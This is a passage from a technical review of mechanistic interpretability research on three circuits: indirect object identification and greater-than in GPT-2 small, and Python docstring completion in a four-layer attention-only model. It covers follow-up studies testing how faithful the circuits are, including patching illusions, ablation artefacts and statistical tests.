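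Rushing and Nanda's results also weaken the idea that backup name movers are a reserve, because on more general text these heads sometimes move names while the regular name movers are intact. The backup heads also began to move names when given the residual stream that the regular name movers receive. The researchers suggest that several heads can move names and that the earliest one usually makes the others unnecessary. They call this speculative and note that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to have such substitutes.

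### The position signal

The S-inhibition heads pass on the position of the repeated name's first occurrence, which Wang and colleagues thought might be encoded as the distance between the two mentions. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for a more specific description. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates an activation as the sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it. In the indirect object circuit, Kissane and colleagues found features that represent a duplicated token's position relative to the word "and".

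In "When Mary and John went to the store", the first John comes after "and"; if the names swap places, he comes before it. The 2022 experiment on longer openings added words at the start, which changed neither the distance between the two Johns nor which side of "and" the first one was on, so its result is compatible with an explanation based on either. The 2026 work on prompt-specific circuits found a feature for the "second item in a parallel pair" at the indirect object, which also marks a name by its place in the pair.

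Sparse autoencoders reproduce activations imperfectly, so their features describe only part of what these layers compute. Kissane and colleagues replaced a layer's attention output with the autoencoder's approximation and measured how well the model still predicted text, on a scale where 0 per cent means replacing the output with zeros and 100 per cent means a perfect copy. The scores were 83 per cent for layer 7 and 76 per cent for layer 8, the two layers that contain the S-inhibition heads. In a sample of 30 features from each layer, they could interpret 70 per cent for layer 7 and 60 per cent for layer 8.

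They also inspected the main features of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and estimated that at least 90 per cent of the heads have several unrelated roles. So a label such as "S-inhibition head" describes a head's role in this task, and may cover little of what the head does in other tasks.

### Patching a single direction

If one direction in an activation represents the position of a name, researchers might find it by patching that direction alone. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the answer in the expected way even though the model does not normally use the direction. For activations a and b from two prompts and a direction v of length 1, the patch replaces b with

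b + (v·a − v·b) v

This gives b the same value along v as a and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged.

The problem arises when v mixes two unsuitable directions, one disconnected and one dormant. The activation along the disconnected direction differs between the prompts but does not affect anything later in the model. The activation along the dormant direction can affect the output but is the same on both prompts. The table uses invented numbers and a v that points equally along both directions.

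| Activation (invented numbers) | Disconnected direction | Dormant direction |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 2 | 0 |
| Prompt B | −2 | 0 |
| Prompt B after the patch from A | 0 | 2 |

Both prompts normally produce a value of 0 in the dormant direction. The patch turns the difference between the prompts in the disconnected direction into a value of 2 in the dormant direction, which changes the answer. An experimenter who sees only the changed answer would conclude that v carries the information.

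In the indirect object task, Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to search an MLP layer for a direction that would change the model's answer, and found one that seemed to encode the position of the names. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites the original measurements, in which patching this direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7 per cent, while patching the entire MLP layer changed it by only 8 per cent. The 2022 study had also found that this layer contributes very little to the circuit.

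Makelov and colleagues considered another explanation, that the layer contains two representations of position that normally cancel out. They thought this implausible because their results suggest that almost every MLP layer between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. The disagreement matters because an account of a circuit has to show that the model uses a direction on ordinary prompts, and a patch may show only that later layers respond to it.

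In the original study, Makelov and colleagues also found a single direction for the same position information in the residual stream, which they consider less prone to the illusion, and confirmed the direction's role with further experiments on the mechanism. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that patching this validated direction also had a larger effect than patching the whole activation, so comparing the two effects is not enough to detect an illusion.

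### Prompts that the stated algorithm cannot solve

The 2022 algorithm, which discards any repeated name, has no answer left when both names occur twice. GPT-2 small often answers such prompts correctly all the same, but Wang and colleagues had tested only the full model on them. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit as well, with 200 prompts of each type:

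- The base prompts have the original form, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to".
- DoubleIO prompts mention the indirect object again: "Mary was happy" follows the opening clause, and John's giving becomes a sentence of its own.
- TripleIO prompts add another sentence, "Mary sat on a bench", before the final one.

Even if the circuit discarded only the most frequent name, it would wrongly predict John on the TripleIO prompts. But its logit difference stayed high on all three prompt types, while the full model's fell.

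| Prompts | Full model | 2022 circuit | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.484 | 3.119 | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.621 |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 0.974 |

On the TripleIO prompts, the circuit's logit difference was more than 2.5 times the full model's. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers isolate a circuit, and called the effect S2 hacking, after S2, the position of the second "John".

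1. In the 2022 circuit, the duplicate token heads and induction heads are active only at the second John, because no other name occurs twice in the original prompts.
2. To run the circuit alone, the experimenters apply mean ablation to everything outside it. On a DoubleIO prompt, this deletes the signal that Mary has occurred twice and keeps the signal about John.
3. The S-inhibition heads receive only the signal about John and steer the name movers away from him. The name movers then copy "Mary".

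In effect, the experimenters removed the evidence for the wrong answer. Attention patterns support this explanation. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second Mary and the second John, but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to John. Duplicate token head 3.0 and induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 show a similar shift. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mainly to John in both, which may be why the full model still tends to predict Mary.

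To find out how the full model handles the new prompts, the researchers restored the deleted paths from the extra mentions of Mary to the duplicate token and previous-token heads. This added 10 edges to the original 110 for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO, and the logit difference fell to 77 and 79 per cent of the full model's, respectively. They repeated the path patching search and found the same heads in the same roles and no important new ones.

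The list of heads therefore generalized better than the written algorithm. The researchers report that the circuits for the new prompts contain all 26 original heads and all the original edges. They built these circuits by adding to the old one, so some of the overlap follows from the method. The renewed search is stronger evidence that the model reuses the heads. The algorithm describes what the heads do when only one name is repeated. When both names are repeated, the model receives signals against both, and the outcome depends on which signal is stronger.

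It is unclear why the signal against John is stronger. Both the model and the DoubleIO circuit did better when Mary came first in the opening clause, and previous-token head 2.2 attended much more to whichever name came first. Nainani and colleagues suggest that this head helps determine which name the model chooses, but left a detailed study to later work. In their example prompts, John is both the giver and the most recent name, so these prompts cannot show whether grammar or recency matters more.

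### Two heads for a symbolic version of the task

The circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 heads, far more than the bare task requires. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny transformers without MLPs or layer normalization only on a symbolic version of the task. Each sequence consists of a start marker, two names, a repeat of one of them, a second marker and the name that was not repeated. Six possible names and two orders give 60 sequences.

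A model with one layer and one head narrowed the answer down to the two names but gave each a probability of about 50 per cent. With two heads in the same layer, the model solved the task perfectly. One head attends about equally to both names in the opening pair and adds roughly the sum of their directions to the residual stream. The other attends to the repeated name and to the name that was not repeated, and adds roughly the right name minus the wrong one. The two outputs combine to

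(right + wrong) + (right − wrong) = 2 × right

so the wrong name cancels out. The division is only approximate, since the second head's output also points partly along the sum.

A model with two layers of one head each reached similar performance by passing information from the first head to the second. The preprint attributes this transfer to queries and values, while the abstract of the version Adhikari published in 2026 attributes it mainly to queries and keys.

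Adhikari argues that circuits in broadly trained models may be more complex than necessary because those models have to learn many tasks at once. The experiment is compatible with this but cannot establish it. Every training batch contained all 60 sequences, so there were no unseen ones to test the model on. The model also never had to recognize names among other words or handle different sentence structures. GPT-2 small has to do both, which may require some of its additional heads.

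### Why a 2026 audit found 80 per cent accuracy

Wang and colleagues reported that GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one on 99.3 per cent of prompts. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, found that the model answered 239 of 300 prompts correctly, or 79.7 per cent. They say their figure is within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but the two percentages measure different things.

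In the audit, the model generated three tokens, taking the most probable one each time, and an answer counted as correct only if the first word was the right name. If the model gives the right name, "Mary", a higher logit than "John" but gives "the" a higher logit than either, the result is a success by Wang and colleagues' measure but a failure by the audit's. Such cases should be fairly common, because the right name had a mean probability of only 49 per cent in the 2022 study.

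Most of the failures involved one of the audit's eight objects, "the keys". The 45 prompts in which someone gave "the keys" produced 42 of the 61 failures, while accuracy on the other 255 prompts was 92.5 per cent. After "gave the keys to", "the car" is as natural as a person's name, which would explain the pattern, although the paper does not report what the model wrote instead. In five runs with different random prompts, overall accuracy ranged from 79.7 to 85.7 per cent, and the failure rate for "the keys" was always at least 75 per cent.

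Moghadasi and Ghaderi also looked for the cause inside the model by comparing the features of a sparse autoencoder on failed and successful prompts. The feature that best separated the two groups had the automatically generated label "cryptographic keys", which suggested that the model was confusing two senses of the word. When they removed the feature from the residual stream, however, accuracy on the 45 prompts fell from 6.7 to 4.4 per cent. A different feature best separated the groups in each of the other four runs. The effect of the object word is robust, but the audit does not explain how the word prevents the model from answering with the right name.

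## The docstring circuit in a four-layer attention-only model

The account of indirect object identification leaves open what the MLPs in GPT-2 small contribute. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) avoided this gap in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* by studying a model without MLPs. They traced how the model fills in an argument name in a Python function's docstring. The model, attn-only-4l, has four layers, 32 attention heads and a 512-dimensional residual stream. It is one of several toy language models that Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, had trained on ordinary text and Python code. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, a later online assessment of the circuit, wrongly places it in GPT-2 small.

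### Choosing the task and altering the prompt

To find a task, the researchers searched the code data for passages that the four-layer model predicted much better than a similar three-layer model did. The clearest case involved docstrings, the descriptions that programmers write at the top of a function. One common style gives each argument its own line, starting with ":param", in the same order as in the function's definition. A prompt in this style, with randomly chosen words, might be:

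```
def port(self, load, size, files, last):
    """sea report
    :param load: green table
    :param size: winter road
    :param
```

The next word should be "files". On such prompts the model predicts the right name about 75 per cent of the time.

The task seemed to require four layers, but the circuit turned out to need only three sequential steps. Nanda suggested that the three-layer model may have lacked data or capacity, since he had trained the models on only 22 billion tokens, about 4 billion of them Python. The researchers later found that three-layer models with MLPs could do the task.

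At least three rules lead to "files" in this example:

- Docstring induction: find the name in the previous docstring line ("size"), look it up in the definition and predict the name that follows it there.
- Line counting: in the third line, predict the third argument.
- Inhibition: predict a name from the definition that has not yet appeared in the docstring, with a preference for earlier ones.

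Heimersheim and Janiak were fairly certain that the model uses at least the first two to some degree, although either would be enough on its own. To isolate docstring induction, they added more names to the definition. For example, if the definition begins "order, old, load, size, files, last", line counting predicts "load" and inhibition predicts "order", while docstring induction still predicts "files".

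Accuracy fell to 56 per cent on the altered prompts, compared with 17 per cent for a random guess among six names. The researchers expected some decline because the altered prompt is odd and its answer less clear. The competing rules may also still favour wrong names, which would explain part of the decline. Mechanistic Validity objects that the tested prompts cannot distinguish matching names from copying by position. This is true of the original prompts but not the altered ones, where the added names make the two rules give different answers.

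### One prompt through the circuit

In the altered example, the model has to detect that "size" came last in the docstring and that "files" follows "size" in the definition. The circuit processes these two facts separately and then matches them.

1. In the definition, head 1.4 copies information about "size" to the comma after it. Head 2.0 then copies it from the comma to "files", so the position of "files" now holds a record of the name before it.
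2. In the docstring, head 0.2 marks "size" as the word that follows "param". At the final "param", head 1.4 uses this mark to find "size" and copies information about it to the final position.
3. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 compute their queries from the "size" information at the final position and their keys from the record at "files". The two match, so the heads attend to "files" and raise its logit.

Step 2 is the induction circuit described earlier, with "param" as the repeated token. Heads 3.0 and 3.6, which the researchers call argument movers, resemble the name movers in GPT-2 small. They attend to all the argument names, but about twice as much to the right answer, "files", as to the others.

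### What the three corruptions revealed

Heimersheim and Janiak found these steps by copying activations from corrupted prompts into the run on the clean prompt. They measured the logit of the right name minus the highest logit among the wrong names. This difference averaged only 0.5 without patching, but the measure is stricter than the one used for indirect objects, which compares the right name with a single wrong one. All the corrupted prompts kept the frame of the docstring and changed only argument names, so the experiments show how the model selects between names, not how it predicts that a name should come next.

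The first corruption replaced "files" in the definition with a random word. Patching the residual stream at that position destroyed the model's performance if done at any point before layer 3. After layer 3, only patching the final position had an effect. At least one head in layer 3 must therefore move the answer from the definition to the final position, and patching individual heads identified 3.0 and 3.6.

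Replacing the names before "files" in the definition revealed the longer route. Replacing "load" had little effect, so the model relies mainly on the immediately preceding name, "size". Information about "size" mattered at "size" before layer 1, mostly at the following comma before layer 2, and at "files" before layer 3. Heads 1.4 and 2.0 had the largest effects at the comma and "files", and their attention patterns fit the route. They also attend to a few other recent tokens, so the researchers called them fuzzy previous token heads.

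The third corruption replaced the names in the docstring and left the definition unchanged. Again, only "size" mattered. In layer 1, head 1.4 moved information from "size" to the final "param".

None of the three corruptions could reveal head 0.2, because its contribution depends on the word "param", which is the same in every prompt. The researchers identified it by replacing an earlier "param" and inspecting the attention patterns in layer 0, and they were less confident about its role. They also made a mistake once by swapping "param" for "arg" as if the two were equivalent, before noticing that the model treats "param" specially.

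Heads 0.5 and 1.2 play supporting roles. Patching head 0.5 changed the logit difference by up to 1.1, but forcing it to attend only to the current token lowered it by less than 0.1. The head therefore mostly converts a token's embedding into another form that later heads use. Head 1.2 appears to make the argument movers attend less to names in the docstring, though its effects were small, at most 0.2.

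### A head with several jobs

In the circuit, head 1.4 attends to recent tokens in the definition and acts as an induction head in the docstring. To see what determines which role it plays, Heimersheim and Janiak gave the model short sequences in which the same token came before and after three random words. With "param" as the repeated token, the head acted as an induction head. With a comma, it attended mostly to the comma itself and the few tokens before it. With most ordinary words, such as "lemon", it attended only to the marker at the start of the text, which the researchers interpreted as inactivity.

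However, the head's behavior does not depend only on the current token. When an equals sign came just before the final comma, the head switched to induction. The researchers suggested that this helps with default values in Python definitions, such as `size=None`.

A follow-up study in November 2023 examined the head on 5,000 prompts from the model's training data, which gave about 5 million attention patterns, one for each token position. The researchers assigned a pattern to a simple behaviour if that behaviour accounted for at least 95 per cent of it. Attention to a few previous tokens was the most common behaviour, followed by inactivity and patterns that fitted no category. Many of the unclassified patterns were still regular. For example, at a new line of code, the head often attended to an earlier new line with a larger indentation.

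The researchers then wrote prompts that elicit three of these behaviours. At the position where the head was active, they forced it to attend only to the start marker. The table shows how often the model's most probable token was the right one, and the mean probability of that token.

| Behaviour of head 1.4 | Right token ranked first, intact | Right token ranked first, ablated | Mean probability, intact | Mean probability, ablated |
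|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 93% | 25% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Bigger indentation | 100% | 4% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Previous tokens | 100% | 80% | 0.87 | 0.40 |

The same intervention at other positions had little effect, so all three behaviours matter to the model's predictions, at least on prompts built to bring them out. The researchers suggested that using one head for several purposes saves parameters, but they made no real progress on explaining how the head switches between them. Someone who labelled the head from the docstring task alone would miss its indentation behaviour.

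### Position from the causal mask

Both "load" and "size" follow "param" in the docstring, so a plain induction head should attend to them equally. Head 1.4 attends much more to "size", the more recent one. This difference hardly changed when Heimersheim and Janiak swapped the position embeddings of the two names, so position embeddings, the obvious explanation, appear to account for little of it.

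A transformer of this kind has another source of information about position. The causal mask prevents a head from attending to later tokens, so a head at the tenth position chooses among ten tokens and a head at the fiftieth among fifty. Head 0.4 gives roughly constant attention scores and attends most to the start marker. In a simplified version, the marker has score *b* and every other token has the same score *s*. At position *n*, softmax then gives the marker the weight

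e^b / (e^b + (n − 1) e^s)

which falls as *n* grows. What the head adds to the residual stream therefore depends on how far the position is from the start, even though the scores themselves contain no information about position.

The researchers tested whether head 1.4 uses information from head 0.4's attention pattern by swapping that pattern between "load" and "size". After the swap, head 1.4 attended more to "load" than to "size", the reverse of its original behavior. Swapping the embeddings had little effect. Together, these results are good evidence that head 0.4 supplies information about the order of the docstring lines.

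### How much the heads can do alone

Heimersheim and Janiak tested the whole circuit by applying resample ablation to every head outside it. They also tried adding heads to the circuit and removing heads from the full model.

| Heads left intact | Right name predicted |
|---|---|
| All 32 | 56% |
| Eight circuit heads (1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6, together with 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.2) | 42% |
| The eight and 1.0 | 48% |
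| The eight and 1.0, 0.1 and 2.3 | 58% |
| All except 0.0 and 2.2 | 72% |

The full model scores 39 percentage points above chance, and the eight heads keep 25 of those points. The differences are less precise than they look, because the researchers describe using batches of 50 prompts, in which 58 and 56 per cent differ by one prompt.

The test also provides little evidence about heads 0.2 and 0.4. They respond mainly to the frame of the docstring, which the corrupted prompts share, so resample ablation would leave their contributions largely intact. Nor does the test check at which token positions the heads act. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that the search for the circuit distinguished between positions, but the final evaluation did not.

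Heimersheim and Janiak lacked the software to test the connections between the heads. Conmy and colleagues did so later, using the circuit as a test case for automatic search. In their setup, the full model had a mean logit difference of 0.48. It fell to −0.62 with only the eight heads and all connections between them, and to −1.6 with only the 37 connections they reconstructed from the original description. In both reduced versions, some wrong name scored higher on average than the right one. The heads seem to depend on connections that the description omits. The graph Conmy and colleagues used did not separate token positions, so it could not distinguish the two functions of head 1.4.

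*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition (2024)* reports a retest with mean ablation on only the prompts that the full model answers correctly. The eight heads retained 79 per cent of the mean logit difference but gave the right answer on only 54 per cent of the prompts. With the three additional heads, the figures rose to 96 and 66 per cent, so a circuit can nearly match the full model's mean logit difference and still get about a third of these prompts wrong.

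In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) also found statistical evidence that the docstring circuit is not equivalent to the full model. If it were, it should score higher than the model on about half of the inputs, but it did so on only 10 per cent. When they removed the circuit, the rest of the model still carried information about the task. It is unclear from their results whether the circuit has superfluous connections. They list it as minimal in the main text but as non-minimal in an appendix, where fewer than half of its connections mattered significantly more than randomly added ones.

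### When deleting heads improves the model

Removing heads 0.0 and 2.2 raised the model's accuracy from 56 to 72 per cent. Those heads belong in the circuit only if it is meant to explain what the model actually predicts, including its mistakes, rather than how the model can find the right name. By that standard, the circuit's accuracy of 58 per cent, though close to the model's 56, is not enough to show that it fully explains the model, because it may lack both heads that help and heads that hinder. The small circuit for indirect objects matched GPT-2 small's average for a similar reason.

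This problem affects the claims about individual steps less. When patching head 2.0 at "files" lowers the right answer's logit in the otherwise intact model, that result shows that the model uses the information there, regardless of how well the eight heads perform on their own.

The altered prompt may also be the only reason heads 0.0 and 2.2 hinder the model. A head that supports line counting would help on the original prompts, where counting lines gives the right answer, and hurt on the altered ones, where the added names make that answer wrong. Heimersheim and Janiak compared head 2.2 to the negative heads in GPT-2 small but left it for later investigation. They did not report how removing the two heads affects accuracy on the original prompts.

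## The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small

The greater-than circuit relies mainly on MLPs, unlike the circuits for indirect objects and docstrings, which consist of attention heads. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible answer, so the model has to compare numbers, and most prompts have many right answers.

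### The task and its two measures

The researchers built their prompts from one template and 120 nouns for things that have a duration, such as "war", "siege" and "marriage". They write the start year as XXYY, where XX is the first two digits and YY is the last two.

Tokenization limited which years Hanna and colleagues could use. GPT-2's tokenizer splits 1732 into "17" and "32", but it keeps common years, such as multiples of 100 and those of the twentieth century, as single tokens. "17" followed by "00" therefore never occurs in the model's ordinary input, and one can't expect the model to predict "00" here. They excluded all single-token years. They also excluded the lowest and highest remaining year of each century as start years, so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong answer.

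A model with a different tokenizer can fail on these prompts for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports 100 per cent accuracy for GPT-2 small and 0 per cent for Llama-3-8B, a much larger model. Llama-3-8B's tokenizer splits a year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, so its training data presumably contained no two-digit token such as "17" followed by the rest of a year.

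Because there are many right answers, a logit difference between two tokens would not capture the behaviour. Hanna and colleagues used two other measures, in which p(y) is the probability of the two-digit year y:

probability difference = Σ_{y > YY} p(y) − Σ_{y ≤ YY} p(y)

cutoff sharpness = p(YY + 1) − p(YY − 1)

Both measures range from −1 to 1. The first measures how much more probability the valid years receive than the invalid ones. A model that always predicted 99 would score perfectly on it whatever the start year, so the researchers added the second measure, which compares the probability of the year just after the start year with that of the year just before it.

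On 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean probability difference of 81.7 per cent and a mean cutoff sharpness of 6.0 per cent. Its most probable answer was always valid. The probabilities it gave to end years dropped 15 to 20 years after the start year, probably because the training data include few wars or sieges that last much longer.

### From the start year to the answer

Hanna and colleagues corrupted prompts by replacing the last two digits of the start year with 01. If those digits were 32, a component that normally favours years above 32 then favours years above 01, including wrong answers such as 15. As in the docstring study, the experiments cannot detect components that only recognize what kind of token should come next.

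The researchers traced the circuit backwards from the logits with path patching. MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest direct effects. Some attention heads had to bring the start year to the end of the prompt, because MLPs cannot move information between positions. Patching paths through the MLPs revealed six more heads: 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11.

All seven heads attend from the last position to YY. The logit lens shows that their outputs raise the logit of YY more than any other token's. Since YY is a wrong answer, the heads appear to supply the number for the comparison, and later components have to do the comparing.

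The MLPs contribute in different ways. For each one, the researchers corrupted either its direct path to the logits or its paths through later MLPs, and measured how much performance fell.

| MLP | Fall from corrupting the direct path | Fall from corrupting the indirect paths | Years whose logits its output raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% | No greater-than pattern |
| 9 | 28% | 32% | Those after the start year |
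| 10 | 56% | 16% | Those after the start year |
| 11 | – | None possible | Roughly the first 50 after the start year |

MLP 8 mainly prepares information for the later MLPs, while MLP 10 mostly affects the answer directly. MLP 11 is in the last layer, so it can only affect the answer directly. Its shorter range of years seems to limit how long the event can last.

### Testing the circuit

Hanna and colleagues then ran the circuit's paths on the original prompt and all other paths on the corrupted prompt. The probability difference was 72.7 per cent, which they report as 89.5 per cent of the original. Cutoff sharpness rose to 8 per cent. This test is stricter than the indirect-object test in one respect, because the MLPs outside the circuit do not all run on the original prompt.

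However, the test covers only the later part of the computation, because all inputs to the seven heads still came from the original prompt. In an appendix, the researchers extended the circuit back to the tokens. MLPs 0 to 3 and heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 process the start year at its own position, and the seven heads then collect the result. This longer circuit had a probability difference of 71.5 per cent, although the heads' queries were still computed from the original input.

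The circuit lost 15 per cent of its performance when the researchers also corrupted the queries and keys. These matter because attention to the start year varies with the year and is particularly weak for 01, so the corruption changes how much information the heads move as well as which information they move.

The reverse experiment gave the circuit the corrupted input and left the rest of the model on the original prompt. The probability difference fell to −36.6 per cent, so invalid years received more probability than valid ones. This makes sense because a circuit that receives 01 raises the probability of years soon after 01, which are too early for most start years. The experiment is good evidence that the circuit determines which year the model compares with, but it does not rule out that other components also carry information about the answer.

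Shi and colleagues later found statistical evidence that they do. They tested a simplified version of the circuit, which Conmy and colleagues had prepared for their work on automatic search, and it failed all three of their strict tests:

- The circuit scored higher than the full model on only 7 per cent of inputs, far from the half expected of an equivalent circuit.
- After the researchers corrupted the circuit, the performance of the rest of the model was still statistically related to that of the full model.
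- They could remove about half of the circuit's edges without making it less faithful.

The circuit still matched the full model significantly better than random circuits with 90 per cent of the model's edges did. It seems to contain the important edges along with many unnecessary ones. These results apply to the simplified version, so they do not show exactly how many edges in the original are unnecessary.

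Shi and colleagues also found that corrupting the circuit did more damage than corrupting the whole model. The effect disappeared with zero ablation, so they warn against judging a circuit only by how much damage removing it does. The same caution applies to the −36.6 per cent figure. Researchers still use the greater-than task to test search algorithms, as *IBCircuit* (2026) does.

Another model may be able to do the task with different components. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) reports that DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate GPT-2, keeps 87.7 per cent of GPT-2's performance on the greater-than task even though it has no layers 9 to 11. But the paper's list of circuit heads does not match the 2023 list, so the paper is weak evidence about this circuit.

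### How neurons combine in MLP 10

Hanna and colleagues corrupted the direct path from each of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons to the logits and found that, for most neurons, this had almost no effect on the task. They then examined the neurons with the largest effects.

Leaving layer normalization aside, neuron i adds

a_i(YY) × u_i(y)

to the logit of output year y. Here a_i(YY) is the neuron's activation for start year YY, and u_i(y) is the fixed effect of its output weights on that logit. The activation can make this pattern of effects larger or smaller, or reverse its sign, but cannot otherwise change its shape. Greater-than requires a different shape for each start year, because the step from invalid to valid years has to move. No single neuron can therefore compute it.

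A sum of neurons can, as an example with two invented neurons and three possible answers shows.

| All numbers invented | Logit of 20 | Logit of 50 | Logit of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A, per unit of activation | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Neuron B, per unit of activation | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Start year 40 (A = 2, B = 0) | −2 | +2 | +2 |
| Start year 70 (A = 1, B = 2) | −3 | −1 | +3 |

Neuron A has the right pattern for a start year of 40, but it would also make 50 more likely when the start year is 70. Adding neuron B corrects this.

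The real neurons are less regular. The fourth most important one raises the logits of later years whatever the start year. The third does almost nothing for start years from about 10 to 50 but has a distinct pattern for the others. The tenth lowers the logits of all years when the start year is near the end of the century and few valid answers remain. Added together, the top ten neurons produce a rough version of greater-than, and the top 100 or 200 produce a sharper one. Repeating the neuron analysis with path patching, which accounts for layer normalization, changed only the magnitude of the patterns.

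Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used a transcoder to look for a simpler description of MLP 10. A transcoder is a wider substitute for an MLP, trained to reproduce its output with only a few units, or features, active at a time. They confirmed that MLP 10 is important and that head 9.1 passes it information about the start year. The features that varied most between prompts were active for start years in a certain range and raised the logits of the years that followed.

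Sets of fewer than 24 transcoder features did the task better than the same number of neurons from MLP 10. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers added the 24th feature, which boosted all years about equally. Even the full transcoder did not match the original MLP. The comparison may underrate what a few well-chosen neurons can do, because Dunefsky and colleagues ranked features and neurons by how much their activations varied, whereas Hanna and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on the answer.

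### Years in order

Neither analysis explains what property of the start year the MLPs respond to. Hanna and colleagues looked for such a property with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They used 97 prompts, one for each start year. When they plotted the input to MLP 8 along two of these directions, the years appeared in order, increasing clockwise. The output of circuit head 7.10 showed the same order, but the output of head 7.8, which is not in the circuit, did not.

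The model's token embeddings already put the years in order, except that 02 to 09 form a separate group. The attention heads would only have to merge the two groups and move the information to the last position. Earlier researchers had found that number representations in small networks trained on modular addition become ordered when the network begins to generalize, so the order in GPT-2 small could be a sign of real arithmetic.

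Hanna and colleagues found little causal evidence for this. Removing the directions they had plotted hardly affected performance. They then removed the start year from the heads' output using LEACE, a method that erases all information about a property that a linear probe could read. The probability difference fell from 81.7 to 64.7 per cent.

The paper describes the loss from removing the linear information as slight, although it is nearly twice the loss from isolating the circuit. The model still kept almost four fifths of its performance, so the MLPs may use the start year in a form that a linear probe cannot detect, or receive it by another route. The interventions support a much weaker conclusion than the ordered plot alone would have suggested.

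### Prompts with the same and different answers

To test whether the circuit works on only one sentence, the researchers tried three related prompts on which GPT-2 small also favours larger numbers. They again isolated the original circuit and measured how much of the model's performance it recovered. The examples below use 32 as YY.

| Prompt | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" | 98.8% |
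| "The price of that watch ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17" | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17" | 67.8% |

The price prompt shows that the circuit also works for numbers that are not dates. On the list of numbers, the model used the whole circuit plus MLP 7 and attention heads 6.1 and 7.11. Adding these three components to the circuit raised the share of the model's performance it recovered to 90.3 per cent.

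GPT-2 small failed on some other prompts, and on these it used a different set of heads and MLPs:

- After "1732 is smaller than 17", any larger two-digit number would be right, but the model always predicted 32.
- After the falling sequence "1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 1632, 16", its predictions were spread about evenly on both sides of 32.
- After "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17", the obvious answer is 05. The model often predicted a number only one higher than the last.

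The first failure is the most informative because the greater-than circuit could have solved the task, but the model does not use it when the prompt states the comparison in words.

The circuit can also be active when it should not be. After "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the right answer is below 32, but the model predicts larger numbers. It makes the same mistake with years BC, where later years have smaller numbers. The original circuit recovered more than 90 per cent of the model's behaviour on both prompts, and corrupting its components improved the answers. The explanation therefore predicts some of the model's errors, which is good evidence that it describes what the model does.

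### Between memorization and arithmetic

Hanna and colleagues conclude that the mechanism lies between memorization and general arithmetic. The heads might bring a start year to the MLPs, which might look up a memorized set of later years. The weak causal role of the number order and the failures on "smaller than" fit a lookup better than a general ability to compare numbers. But the model uses the same circuit for dates and prices, so it has learned more than a list of complete sentences. The experiments do not determine whether the mechanism is closer to memorization or to general arithmetic.

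The researchers also say that GPT-2 small recognizes, imperfectly, when a prompt calls for a larger number, but another of their experiments weakens this claim. They gave the model random sequences of four-digit numbers from the same century and had it predict the next number. After short sequences, it mostly predicted a number larger than the last. This preference faded gradually as the sequences grew longer and was gone by about 20 numbers. The same circuit was responsible for it. Predicting a larger number may therefore be partly a default that some contexts suppress, and not only a response to sentences about duration.

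Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found a similar preference in the weights of an attention head. Successor heads raise the logit of the next item in an ordered series, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". The head they studied most closely, in Pythia-1.4B, also favours later items over earlier ones. If heads in GPT-2 small have this bias, it could contribute to the wrong answers about when a war started, but the study did not test those prompts.

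Some of the components also work on series other than years. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, examined how GPT-2 small continues series of numerals, number words and months. Removing head 9.1 from their circuit lowered performance by 35, 28 and 43 per cent respectively, and removing MLP 9 lowered it by more than 90 per cent on all three. They also found head 7.11, one of the two heads that Hanna and colleagues had to add for the list of numbers. This overlap is evidence against a mechanism that stores only pairs of years, but MLP 9 could still hold a separate set of memorized answers for each kind of series.

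## Modular addition: the algorithm behind grokking and whether other networks learn it

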